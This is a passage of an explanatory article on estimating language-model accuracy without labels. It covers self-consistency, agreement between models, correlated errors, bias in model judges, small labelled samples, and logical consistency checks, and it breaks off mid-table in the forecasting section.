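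Agreement may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models get larger. Suppose that in every 100 answers, a small model makes 20 errors that change when it is asked again and 10 that stay the same, while a larger model makes 5 that change and 10 that stay the same. The larger model makes half as many errors, but agreement cannot detect two thirds of them, compared with one third for the small model.

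On four models, semantic entropy detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and self-consistent errors with 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This is almost true by definition, because an error that the model repeats every time has the lowest possible entropy. The drop in other signals is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. Probes did best of the methods that use one model, with 0.69 to 0.86. These are small networks that Tan and colleagues trained on labelled examples to read the model's internal state.

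### Asking in different words

A model may repeat an answer only because of how the question is presented. Ding found, for example, that part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. Rewording a question or shuffling its options could expose such answers, so a developer might trust an answer more if the model still gives it after the change.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), of the investment company Vanguard, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used 200 questions from each of four financial collections. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) curriculum and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

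They altered the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each kind. Some alterations changed only the question's form, by paraphrasing it, translating it into Spanish, French or German, or shuffling the options. Others added irrelevant text or true background facts, or reversed the meaning so that a different answer became correct. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them.

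Each observation compares a model's answer to the original question with its answers to the three variants of one kind. Six combinations of tested, writing and checking models gave 23,170 observations. To calculate the consistency score, the entropy of the four answers is divided by its maximum possible value, and the result is subtracted from 1. The score is 1 if all four answers agree, 0.59 if three agree, and 0 if all are different. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 0.8 or more as high.

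| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The last column supports using the method. A developer who kept only the high-consistency answers would cut the error rate by a third without using any labels, from 8.7% (2,014 ÷ 23,170) to 5.8% (1,213 ÷ 20,792). However, this would discard about a tenth of the answers, and two thirds of the discarded answers are right.

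This filter passes 93% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It raises the odds of a right answer from 10.5 to 16.1, a factor of about 1.5. Reducing the error rate to 1% would require a factor of more than 9.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60% of all errors had high consistency, so a developer who treated every high-consistency answer as correct would accept most of the errors. High-consistency answers were still less likely to be wrong than the others, because they made up about 90% of all answers but only 60% of the errors.

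They also report that in 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. They take this as evidence of a stable preference for a wrong answer rather than random error. The figure probably says more about the scoring than about the models. It corresponds to 942 errors, which is exactly the number of high-consistency errors in the three multiple-choice collections:

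| Collection | Errors | With high consistency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

A multiple-choice question can score 0.8 or more only if all four of its answers are the same, so every high-consistency error in the multiple-choice collections would have to be identical across the variants. The remaining 22.3% matches the errors in FinQA, where answers are free-form and the program may have treated the same number written differently as different answers. The paper doesn't discuss this match.

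This scoring also affects the claim that a stricter threshold doesn't help. As Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, high-consistency errors fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations, with most of the fall before 0.6. But multiple-choice questions can't score between 0.59 and 1, so moving the threshold within that range doesn't affect them. More variants per question would give a finer scale and might separate some errors from right answers, although Ding's 50 replies per question did not do so for GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

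Paraphrasing a question did not expose more errors than repeating it. With paraphrases, 5.3% of GPT-5.5's observations and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's were high-consistency errors. When Zhang and colleagues kept the question and varied only the reasoning instructions, the figures were 4.9% and 5.0%. Reversing the question's meaning produced the largest difference between the models, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

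The two models also made many of the same errors. On the 4,264 observations they had in common, they shared 282 errors, about six times the 45 or so expected if their errors had been independent. Both models were highly consistent on 159 of the shared errors. Some overlap is natural, because a hard question is hard for both models, and one such question can appear under up to ten kinds of change. Asking a second model would still not have exposed these errors, which matters for estimates that compare several models.

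Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because two models that both answer correctly would appear to be consistently wrong together. Zhang and colleagues chose professional exam questions partly because the official answers are unambiguous, which reduces this risk for three of the four collections.

The study covers only finance, and its 23,170 observations come from 800 questions. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the proportions hold in law, medicine or engineering. They recommend measuring the share of consistent errors on a small labelled sample before trusting a consistency filter in a new field.

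### The consistent-to-inconsistent ratio

Some methods compare the model's answers with information from another source. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025), language models sort texts into categories, such as the intention behind a bank customer's message or the emotion in a comment. A user labels 5% of the texts. A small model that represents texts by their meaning gives each remaining text the label of the most similar labelled examples.

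The language model labels every text twice, once before seeing the small model's label and once after. A text counts as consistent if both labels match the small model's. The score is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones, so 800 consistent and 200 inconsistent texts give a score of 4.

Across ten datasets, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.86 for GPT-4o mini, 0.81 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. All four are older models, and the method isn't fully label-free because the user supplies the 5%.

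The correlations show that the ratio can predict which datasets a given model will do well on, but not that it can find the best model. Chen and colleagues report that the model with the highest ratio was also the most accurate on six of the ten datasets. However, Gemini had the highest ratio on all ten, so a developer who always chose Gemini would have done equally well without calculating the ratio. On one dataset, Gemini was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

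### Having a model check its own output

Developers increasingly have a model write something and then review it, which works only if the model applies the same standard both times. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures whether models do this. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the rewritten question. In another, it produces an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. The tests need no labels because the model's second response should match the instruction it was given for the first.

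They ran 3,951 such checks on ten models, covering 491 concepts, and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Average scores on the individual tests ranged from −0.08 to 0.91. Models could agree with themselves almost perfectly when listing wrong attributes of a concept and still score only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. They estimated that a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

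The evidence for this relationship is limited because it comes from differences between only ten models. Across concepts within the same model, self-consistency did not predict which ones the model would get wrong. Some models may also tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would raise their agreement scores even if they had no consistent grasp of the concept.

Much of the association came from one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later judges its own explanation. The researchers connect this with triage mistakes in which a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out the warning signs that should send a patient to hospital. A model that omits these signs when writing and doesn't notice the omission when reviewing is consistent, but its review adds no protection.

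### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal calculations might contain evidence about an answer that its replies don't show. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses such evidence to score a single response, without repeated sampling.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step collects information from other parts of the text and a feed-forward step transforms the result. Both steps change the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Circe combines three measurements:

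- how closely the changes made by attention in earlier layers match the direction of the changes that attention causes in the feed-forward steps of later layers
- how far the internal state moves and how much it turns from layer to layer
- how probable the model considered the tokens it wrote

Miao and colleagues found that right answers tended to score higher on each of these. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions. Circe's average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.60 for token probability alone. Circe did best in mathematics, at 0.77, and worst on general knowledge, at 0.66. The extra calculation took 0.67 seconds per response, while generating the response took 3.69 seconds, so it takes much less time than drawing ten samples.

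Circe would add most to agreement-based estimates by detecting errors that a model would repeat every time, but the averages don't show how well it does this. Tan and colleagues' probes suggest that internal states contain some evidence about those errors, but the researchers needed labelled examples to train the probes. Circe also requires access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give customers.

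Circe also relies on labels in practice. Miao and colleagues used labelled answers to a fifth of the questions to choose the weight of each measurement. The best weights varied widely between subjects. Within the score for internal signals, the match between attention and feed-forward changes received 96% of the weight for general knowledge but 7% for reasoning. A developer without labels in a new subject would have to guess which weights to use.

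## Estimating quality from agreement between models

If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking it again won't expose the mistake, but another model may answer differently. Comparing several models can also show how accurate each one is without labels, provided they make mistakes independently. Statisticians worked out how to do this in the 1970s for human observers such as doctors. Language models often fail the main condition, independence, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

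### Estimating answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered several observers who classify the same cases when nobody knows the true classifications. Their method starts with a guess at the true classifications and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those error rates to work out the most likely classifications, giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

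Suppose three models answer many two-option questions. Their errors are independent, and their true accuracies, which the method has to estimate, are 90%, 80% and 70%. The table shows how often each pattern of agreement occurs, and the probability that the majority answer is right, as calculated in the first and last rounds.

| How the models answer | Share of questions | Majority right, first round | Majority right, last round |
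|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Model 3 disagrees with the others | 23% | 93% | 94% |
| Model 2 disagrees with the others | 15% | 83% | 84% |
| Model 1 disagrees with the others | 11% | 70% | 51% |

The initial guess is that the majority is always right. Model 1 is in the minority on 11% of the questions, so its estimated accuracy is 89%. The same count gives 85% for model 2 and 77% for model 3.

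The next step uses these accuracies to estimate which answers are right. At 89% accuracy, model 1 gives 8.1 right answers for every wrong one. The ratios for models 2 and 3 are 5.7 and 3.3, and since their errors are independent, we can multiply these to get about 19 when the two models agree. If model 1 disagrees with both, the odds that the majority is right are therefore 19 to 8.1, a probability of 70%.

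Model 1's accuracy can now be counted again, with credit for the chance that it was right when the others outvoted it:

0.51 × 0.99 + 0.23 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.83 + 0.11 × 0.30 ≈ 0.88

The new estimates for the three models are 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring them to 90%, 80% and 70%. At those accuracies, when model 1 disagrees with the other two, it is almost as likely to be right as they are, although a simple vote would always go against it. The method therefore gives a confidence for each answer as well as an accuracy for each model.

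Dawid and Skene's full version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, because a doctor may miss an illness more often than diagnose one that isn't there. The alternating procedure can settle on a wrong solution if the initial guess is poor.

### Solving for accuracy directly

With three models and two options, a short formula gives the same accuracies. Let *s* be twice a model's accuracy minus 1, so that a model that guesses has an *s* of 0 and a perfect model has an *s* of 1. Let *c* be twice the agreement rate of two models minus 1. Models 1 and 2 agree if both are right or both are wrong, and with independent errors this works out to:

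*c*₁₂ = *s*₁ × *s*₂

The other two pairs give *c*₁₃ = *s*₁ × *s*₃ and *c*₂₃ = *s*₂ × *s*₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes models 2 and 3:

*s*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ ÷ *c*₂₃)

In the example, models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *s*₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = 0.8, an accuracy of 90%. The corresponding formulas give *s*₂ = 0.6 and *s*₃ = 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

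The same agreement rates would also fit the reversed accuracies, here 10%, 20% and 30%, as with a single model's agreement with itself. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) points out this ambiguity and resolves it by assuming that most of the models do better than chance. One model that does worse than chance doesn't spoil the estimates, because it can be identified by its disagreement with the others more than half the time. But if most of the models get the same trick questions wrong, the estimates will be reversed.

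The formula also works for questions with *k* options if wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Then *s* is (*k* × accuracy − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1), and *c* is the same expression with agreement in place of accuracy.

Dividing by *c*₂₃ makes the estimate sensitive to noise when models 2 and 3 are weak. With 1,000 questions, the random error in their agreement rate alone gives model 1's estimated accuracy a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. If either were guessing, *c*₂₃ would be close to zero and the estimate would be meaningless.

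### Many models and logical constraints

With more than three models, different sets of three give slightly different answers on real data. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi and colleagues, 2014) uses all the pairs at once. It arranges the models' covariances, which take the place of *c*, in a square table. If errors are independent, every entry off the diagonal is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Finding the table's leading eigenvector, a standard calculation, gives these numbers up to a common scale, which is enough to rank the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no.

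Platanios and colleagues also use the logical relations between categories, which agreement rates leave out. They worked with programs that decide whether a phrase such as "Boston" belongs to a category such as city, animal or lake. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one program labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. A program that accepts something as a cat but rejects it as an animal has also made a mistake. Such contradictions can expose an error even when all the programs agree on each separate question.

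The method expresses these facts as rules. For example, if a phrase is really a city and a program labels it an animal, that program has made an error. Other rules connect each program's output and error rate with the unknown true answer, and a weaker rule is that programs are usually right. Every statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1, and the method searches for the answers and error rates that break the rules as little as possible.

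The table gives the gap between the estimated and true error rates in percentage points, averaged over the programs. The paper reports total gaps over all programs, so these figures are its totals divided by the number of programs.

| Method | 7 categories, with constraints | 11 categories, with constraints | 15 categories, no constraints | Brain scans, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
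| Majority vote taken as correct | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dawid and Skene | not tested | not tested | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Constraints helped, since the best earlier method missed by 3.8 and 4.9 points on the two collections that had them. Without constraints, a plain majority vote did nearly as well as the rules. On the 15 categories, it did much better than Dawid and Skene's method and was better than the rules at finding the true answers. So a more elaborate estimator isn't always worth using. The programs tested were also simple classifiers that used different kinds of evidence, so independent errors were more plausible for them than for language models.

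### When models share errors

In the three-model example, models 2 and 3 are both wrong on 6% of the questions because their errors are independent. If they were instead both wrong on 10%, with the same accuracies and with model 1's errors still independent of theirs, they would agree on 70% of the questions instead of 62%, and *c*₂₃ would rise from 0.24 to 0.40.

| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 2 and 3 share errors |
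|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 76% |

The formula now ranks model 2 first. A small overlap in two models' errors lowered the estimate for the best model by nine points and raised the estimates for the other two. We can't detect this from the three agreement rates alone, because three accuracies can fit them exactly.

A fourth model allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they are, *c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄, *c*₁₃ × *c*₂₄ and *c*₁₄ × *c*₂₃ all equal the product of the four values of *s*. If the fourth model were 75% accurate, each product would be 0.096. With the shared errors, *c*₁₄ × *c*₂₃ would be 0.16 while the others stayed at 0.096, which would show that the errors aren't independent. The check still wouldn't show whether models 2 and 3 share errors or models 1 and 4 do.

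It also misses errors that all the models share equally. For example, every model might be right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. All the products would then match, and the estimate of each model's accuracy would be 92% instead of the true 80%, the same as if a single model were asked twice. Adding more models with the same weaknesses doesn't reduce the error.

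### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. They counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
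| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A developer who treated their answers as independent evidence would count nearly the same evidence twice.

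Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces how often they make the same mistakes. When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

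These percentages cover only which wrong option models choose, not whether they tend to fail on the same questions. Choosing the same wrong option has, on its own, a limited effect on the accuracy estimates for good models. If three models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, fail independently, and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when two of them fail together, the formula estimates their accuracy at 72%. For models that are right 50% of the time, it gives 59%. Failing on the same questions can distort the estimates much more, as the example of the misleading questions shows.

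*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that covers both effects. It takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the rate expected if their errors were independent, and divides by the largest possible excess. The result is 0 for models with independent errors and 1 for identical models. Models 2 and 3 in the example would agree 62% of the time by chance and actually agree 70% of the time, so their similarity is (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.21. Even this modest similarity was enough to produce the wrong ranking. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final choices. Calculating the chance level requires labels, so the measure can diagnose shared errors on a labelled benchmark but can't correct for them on new, unlabelled questions.

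Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions made models only slightly more alike, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, estimates based on agreement will become less trustworthy as models improve and labels become harder to get.

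Both studies mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier, but newer models' errors still overlap. In the 2026 finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared about six times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent.

### Ranking models by mutual grading

In Dhurandhar and colleagues' ranking method, each of three models picks the worse of the other two. The three-model example shows why this can work. Suppose each model grades the others by how often their answers match its own. Models 1 and 2 both pick model 3, because it matches their answers less often than they match each other's. Model 3 picks model 2, which matches it slightly less often than model 1 does, but two of the three picks correctly identify model 3 as the worst.

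This ranking is more robust to shared errors than the accuracy formula. When models 2 and 3 share enough errors to agree 70% of the time, models 1 and 2 still match model 3 least, so model 3 still ranks last. But if models 2 and 3 agree more than 74% of the time, both match model 1 least, and the method removes the best model first. This requires models 2 and 3 to be wrong together on just over 12% of the questions instead of 6%.

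Goel and colleagues show the same bias in real grading. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

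The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since an accurate judge resembles other accurate models and ought to score them well. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Barring models from judging their own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

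Kim and colleagues used a strong model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated that of stronger ones. The overstatement is a sign of shared errors. If errors were independent, a judge that is right 80% of the time would agree with a model that is right 60% of the time on only about 51% of four-option questions, so the judge would understate the model's accuracy. Models stronger than the judge lose credit because the judge marks them wrong on questions that they answer correctly and it does not.

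Newer ranking methods try to model the judges' faults. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from the same year. Xu and colleagues' *A judge-aware ranking framework for evaluating large language models without ground truth* builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and turns the difference in strength into a probability of winning. A difference of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. The framework also gives each judge a factor for how well it tells good answers from bad. If the factor multiplies the difference, a judge with a factor of 2 would choose the stronger model 88% of the time, and a judge with a factor of 0 would choose at random. This reduces the influence of careless judges, but models favored by a bias that all the judges share would still look better than they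 are. *CARE* addresses this problem by separating true quality from other influences on several judges' scores, such as a liking for long answers.

### Adding a few labels

Even a small labelled sample can resolve ambiguities that agreement between models cannot. For example, twenty labels are plenty to distinguish a group of models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from one with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Labels can also correct for a judge's bias, and the standard method for this is prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023).

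Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and a judge accepts 80% of the answers. A person checks 200 of them and finds that 150, or 75%, are right. The judge had accepted 164 of these 200, or 82%, so its acceptance rate was 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from its overall rate of 80% gives an estimate that 73% of the 10,000 answers are right.

The labels alone would have given 75%. The judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than the rest, and the method corrects for this. It also corrects for the judge's bias, which the labelled sample measures. The precision of the estimate depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the truth from one answer to the next. If the judge was wrong about 20 of the 200 answers, the standard error falls from 3.1 percentage points to 2.2, which would otherwise take about 380 labels. A later version, PPI++,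 adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get, so a useless judge has little influence.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines a few labels with the outputs of several models. Its method, which descends from Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating the probable answer to each unlabelled question and estimating the scores the models tend to give for each true answer. The labelled questions keep their known answers throughout, which fixes the direction of the estimates.

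Unlike the original, the method uses each model's probabilities as well as its final choice. It also estimates the pattern of all the models' scores together, so it doesn't have to assume that their errors are independent. It can detect a group of questions on which two models are often confidently wrong together, if the labels or the other models help to identify that group.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested it on hospital records, toxic comments, molecules and two kinds of text classification, with 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. On average, its error was 5.1 times smaller than that of using the labels alone and 2.4 times smaller than that of the next best method. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so getting the same 5.1-fold reduction from labelling alone would take about 26 times as many labels.

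That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Labels alone are a weak baseline when there are only 20 of them, and the average covers four measures, including calibration error, which is particularly hard to estimate from a small sample. The gain in estimating accuracy may be smaller. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers and a probability for each, so it suits sorting news articles into topics better than marking essays.

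### Cheap signals for finer questions

A single accuracy figure doesn't show where a model fails, but measuring accuracy separately for easy and hard questions takes many labels. Zhang and colleagues designed LACE to address this problem. For every answer, it collects six easily obtained signals: a judge's average score, how much that score varies with the wording of the judge's instructions, the model's stated confidence, and comparisons with the answers of three other models. LACE then corrects the labelled average as prediction-powered inference does, but chooses the weights of the six signals separately for each difficulty level or text length.

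They tested three models on eight benchmarks, using 500 questions from each benchmark and labels for 50, 100 or 200 of those questions. They measured relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error with labels alone divided by the mean squared error with the method. The table shows the range of relative efficiency across the three label counts for some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Claude Haiku 3 | Ministral 3B | Qwen3 32B |
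|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 6.2 to 7.0 | 5.4 to 7.4 | 5.7 to 8.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 5.3 to 6.0 | 8.0 to 11.0 | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 to 4.7 | 4.7 to 4.9 | 2.7 to 5.0 |

The average over all the tests was 5.5. The best competing method, which uses all the signals to predict whether each answer is right, reached 2.6. Several versions of prediction-powered inference did worse than using labels alone, but Zhang and colleagues had to adapt some of them to a task they weren't designed for, so the comparison was uneven.

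Relative efficiency can somewhat overstate how many extra labels the signals replace. On HellaSwag with Haiku 3, where the relative efficiency was 5.3, LACE with 50 labels had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for 50 labels alone and 3.2 for 200 labels alone. Adding the signals therefore reduced the error slightly less than quadrupling the labels did.

The figures also describe how well LACE recovers accuracy on those particular 500 questions. A developer usually wants to know how a model will do on other questions of the same kind, and the 500 are a sample of those. For this purpose, no method can make 200 labels more informative than labels for all 500, so the gain can't exceed 500/200, or 2.5. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, an efficiency of 5.4 falls to about 2 with 200 labels and to a little under 4 with 50.

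The gains were also smaller when Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each school grade or difficulty level instead of smoothing across neighbouring levels. For Qwen3 32B on school science questions, relative efficiency fell to 0.3 with 50 labels, so LACE made the estimates worse. Fifty labels spread over eleven grades leave fewer than five per grade, too few to choose weights for six signals.

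### How many labels a judge can save

In the main tests of LACE, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the three it graded. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller.

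An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones. Every answer it accepts is then right, so uncertainty remains only in the rejected fifth, half of which are right. The variance that determines how many labels are needed falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

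The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is clearly more accurate than the model, so the large gains with Opus 4.6 don't contradict it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Opus with much weaker models, the average efficiency fell from 5.5 to 4.5 with GPT-OSS-20B and 3.8 with Llama-3.1-8B. These results don't contradict the limit either, even though Llama is probably no better than Qwen3 32B, one of the models it graded. They average over weaker graded models as well, combine several signals, and measure accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions, while the limit concerns one judge's verdicts and accuracy on questions in general.

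Combining a strong judge with a few hundred labels can therefore work well for a developer whose model is weaker than the best available. A company testing a model that is better than any other has no stronger judge, so it can expect a single judge to reduce the number of labels it needs by at most half.

Several judges together might do better than one. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and a judge that accurate could exceed the limit for a model with 85% accuracy. The majority's accuracy falls toward 80% as the three models share more errors, and Goel and colleagues found that the most accurate models were the most similar to each other.

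## Using logical relations between answers

When several models give the same wrong answer, comparing them doesn't expose the mistake. But the wrong answer may still contradict one model's own answer to a related question. For example, a program might label something a cat but not an animal.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a developer has 100 statements in 50 pairs, and exactly one statement in each pair is true. A model calls both statements true in 10 of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains one error, so the model made at least 10 errors. In the other 40 pairs it calls one statement true and the other false, so it is either right about both or wrong about both. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

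Like agreement across repeated samples, a test of logical consistency gives little more than an upper limit on accuracy. But it can catch errors that repeated sampling misses, because a model can answer each of two questions the same way every time and still contradict itself.

The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 45% to its negation. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is off by 7.5 points or more. The model would also lose money if it bet at those probabilities. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, so it would spend $1.15 and get back exactly $1.

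A forecaster who gives 50% to the event and 50% to its negation passes this test without knowing anything about the event. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that is almost certain to happen, and 90% to its negation, also passes.

### Testing models that may exceed their graders

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency tests for models that might become better at a task than the people grading them. Each test uses questions that are related in a way people can verify, so that a known relation must hold between the right answers. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model must give the team at least as high a probability of surviving the group stage as of winning the World Cup.

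Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where programs already play far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and neither king can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions that they generated, the rating changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to 0% after that move was played.

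The number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6 when the program searched eight times as many positions before rating a board. An algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The failure rate therefore depends partly on how hard the tester looks, so a low rate doesn't mean the model makes few errors.

The researchers also tested two OpenAI models on questions about the future. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly. For negation, this means that the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The last column shows the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

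| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, considering the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Running totals, such as people who have climbed Everest, never fall | 42% | 16% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% | 69% |

The stronger model was more consistent, though only slightly so on Bayes' rule, the most complicated of the four rules. Random variation between replies explained less than a fifth of the bad failures on rewording. The special instruction fixed most of the negation failures but didn't help with the other rules, so a developer who trains a model to pass one test can't assume that it will pass the rest. The rise on Bayes' rule is only five of 51 sets of questions and may be due to chance.

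In a third task, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record. Lawyers can see that these decisions are inconsistent even if they disagree about who should get bail.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Finding errors is easier than estimating how good a forecaster is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency could be used to estimate forecaster quality. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles, all resolved after the models' training data ended. They built forecasters from eight language models and had a language model write sets of logically related questions for each of ten consistency rules.

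They measure a violation by how much money a trader could be sure of making from it. For an event with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, the measure is:

*V* = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

For forecasts of 70% and 45%, *V* is about 0.024. This is the profit a trader could make from an automatic bookmaker that posts the model's probabilities and pays anyone who improves them. A trader who moves the first forecast to 63% and the second to 37% gains about 2.4 cents for every dollar the bookmaker has put up, whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed if *V* is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. An error of the same size raises *V* more when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but their *V* is 0.057.

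They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

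| Rule | Does "always 50%" pass? | Platform questions | News questions |
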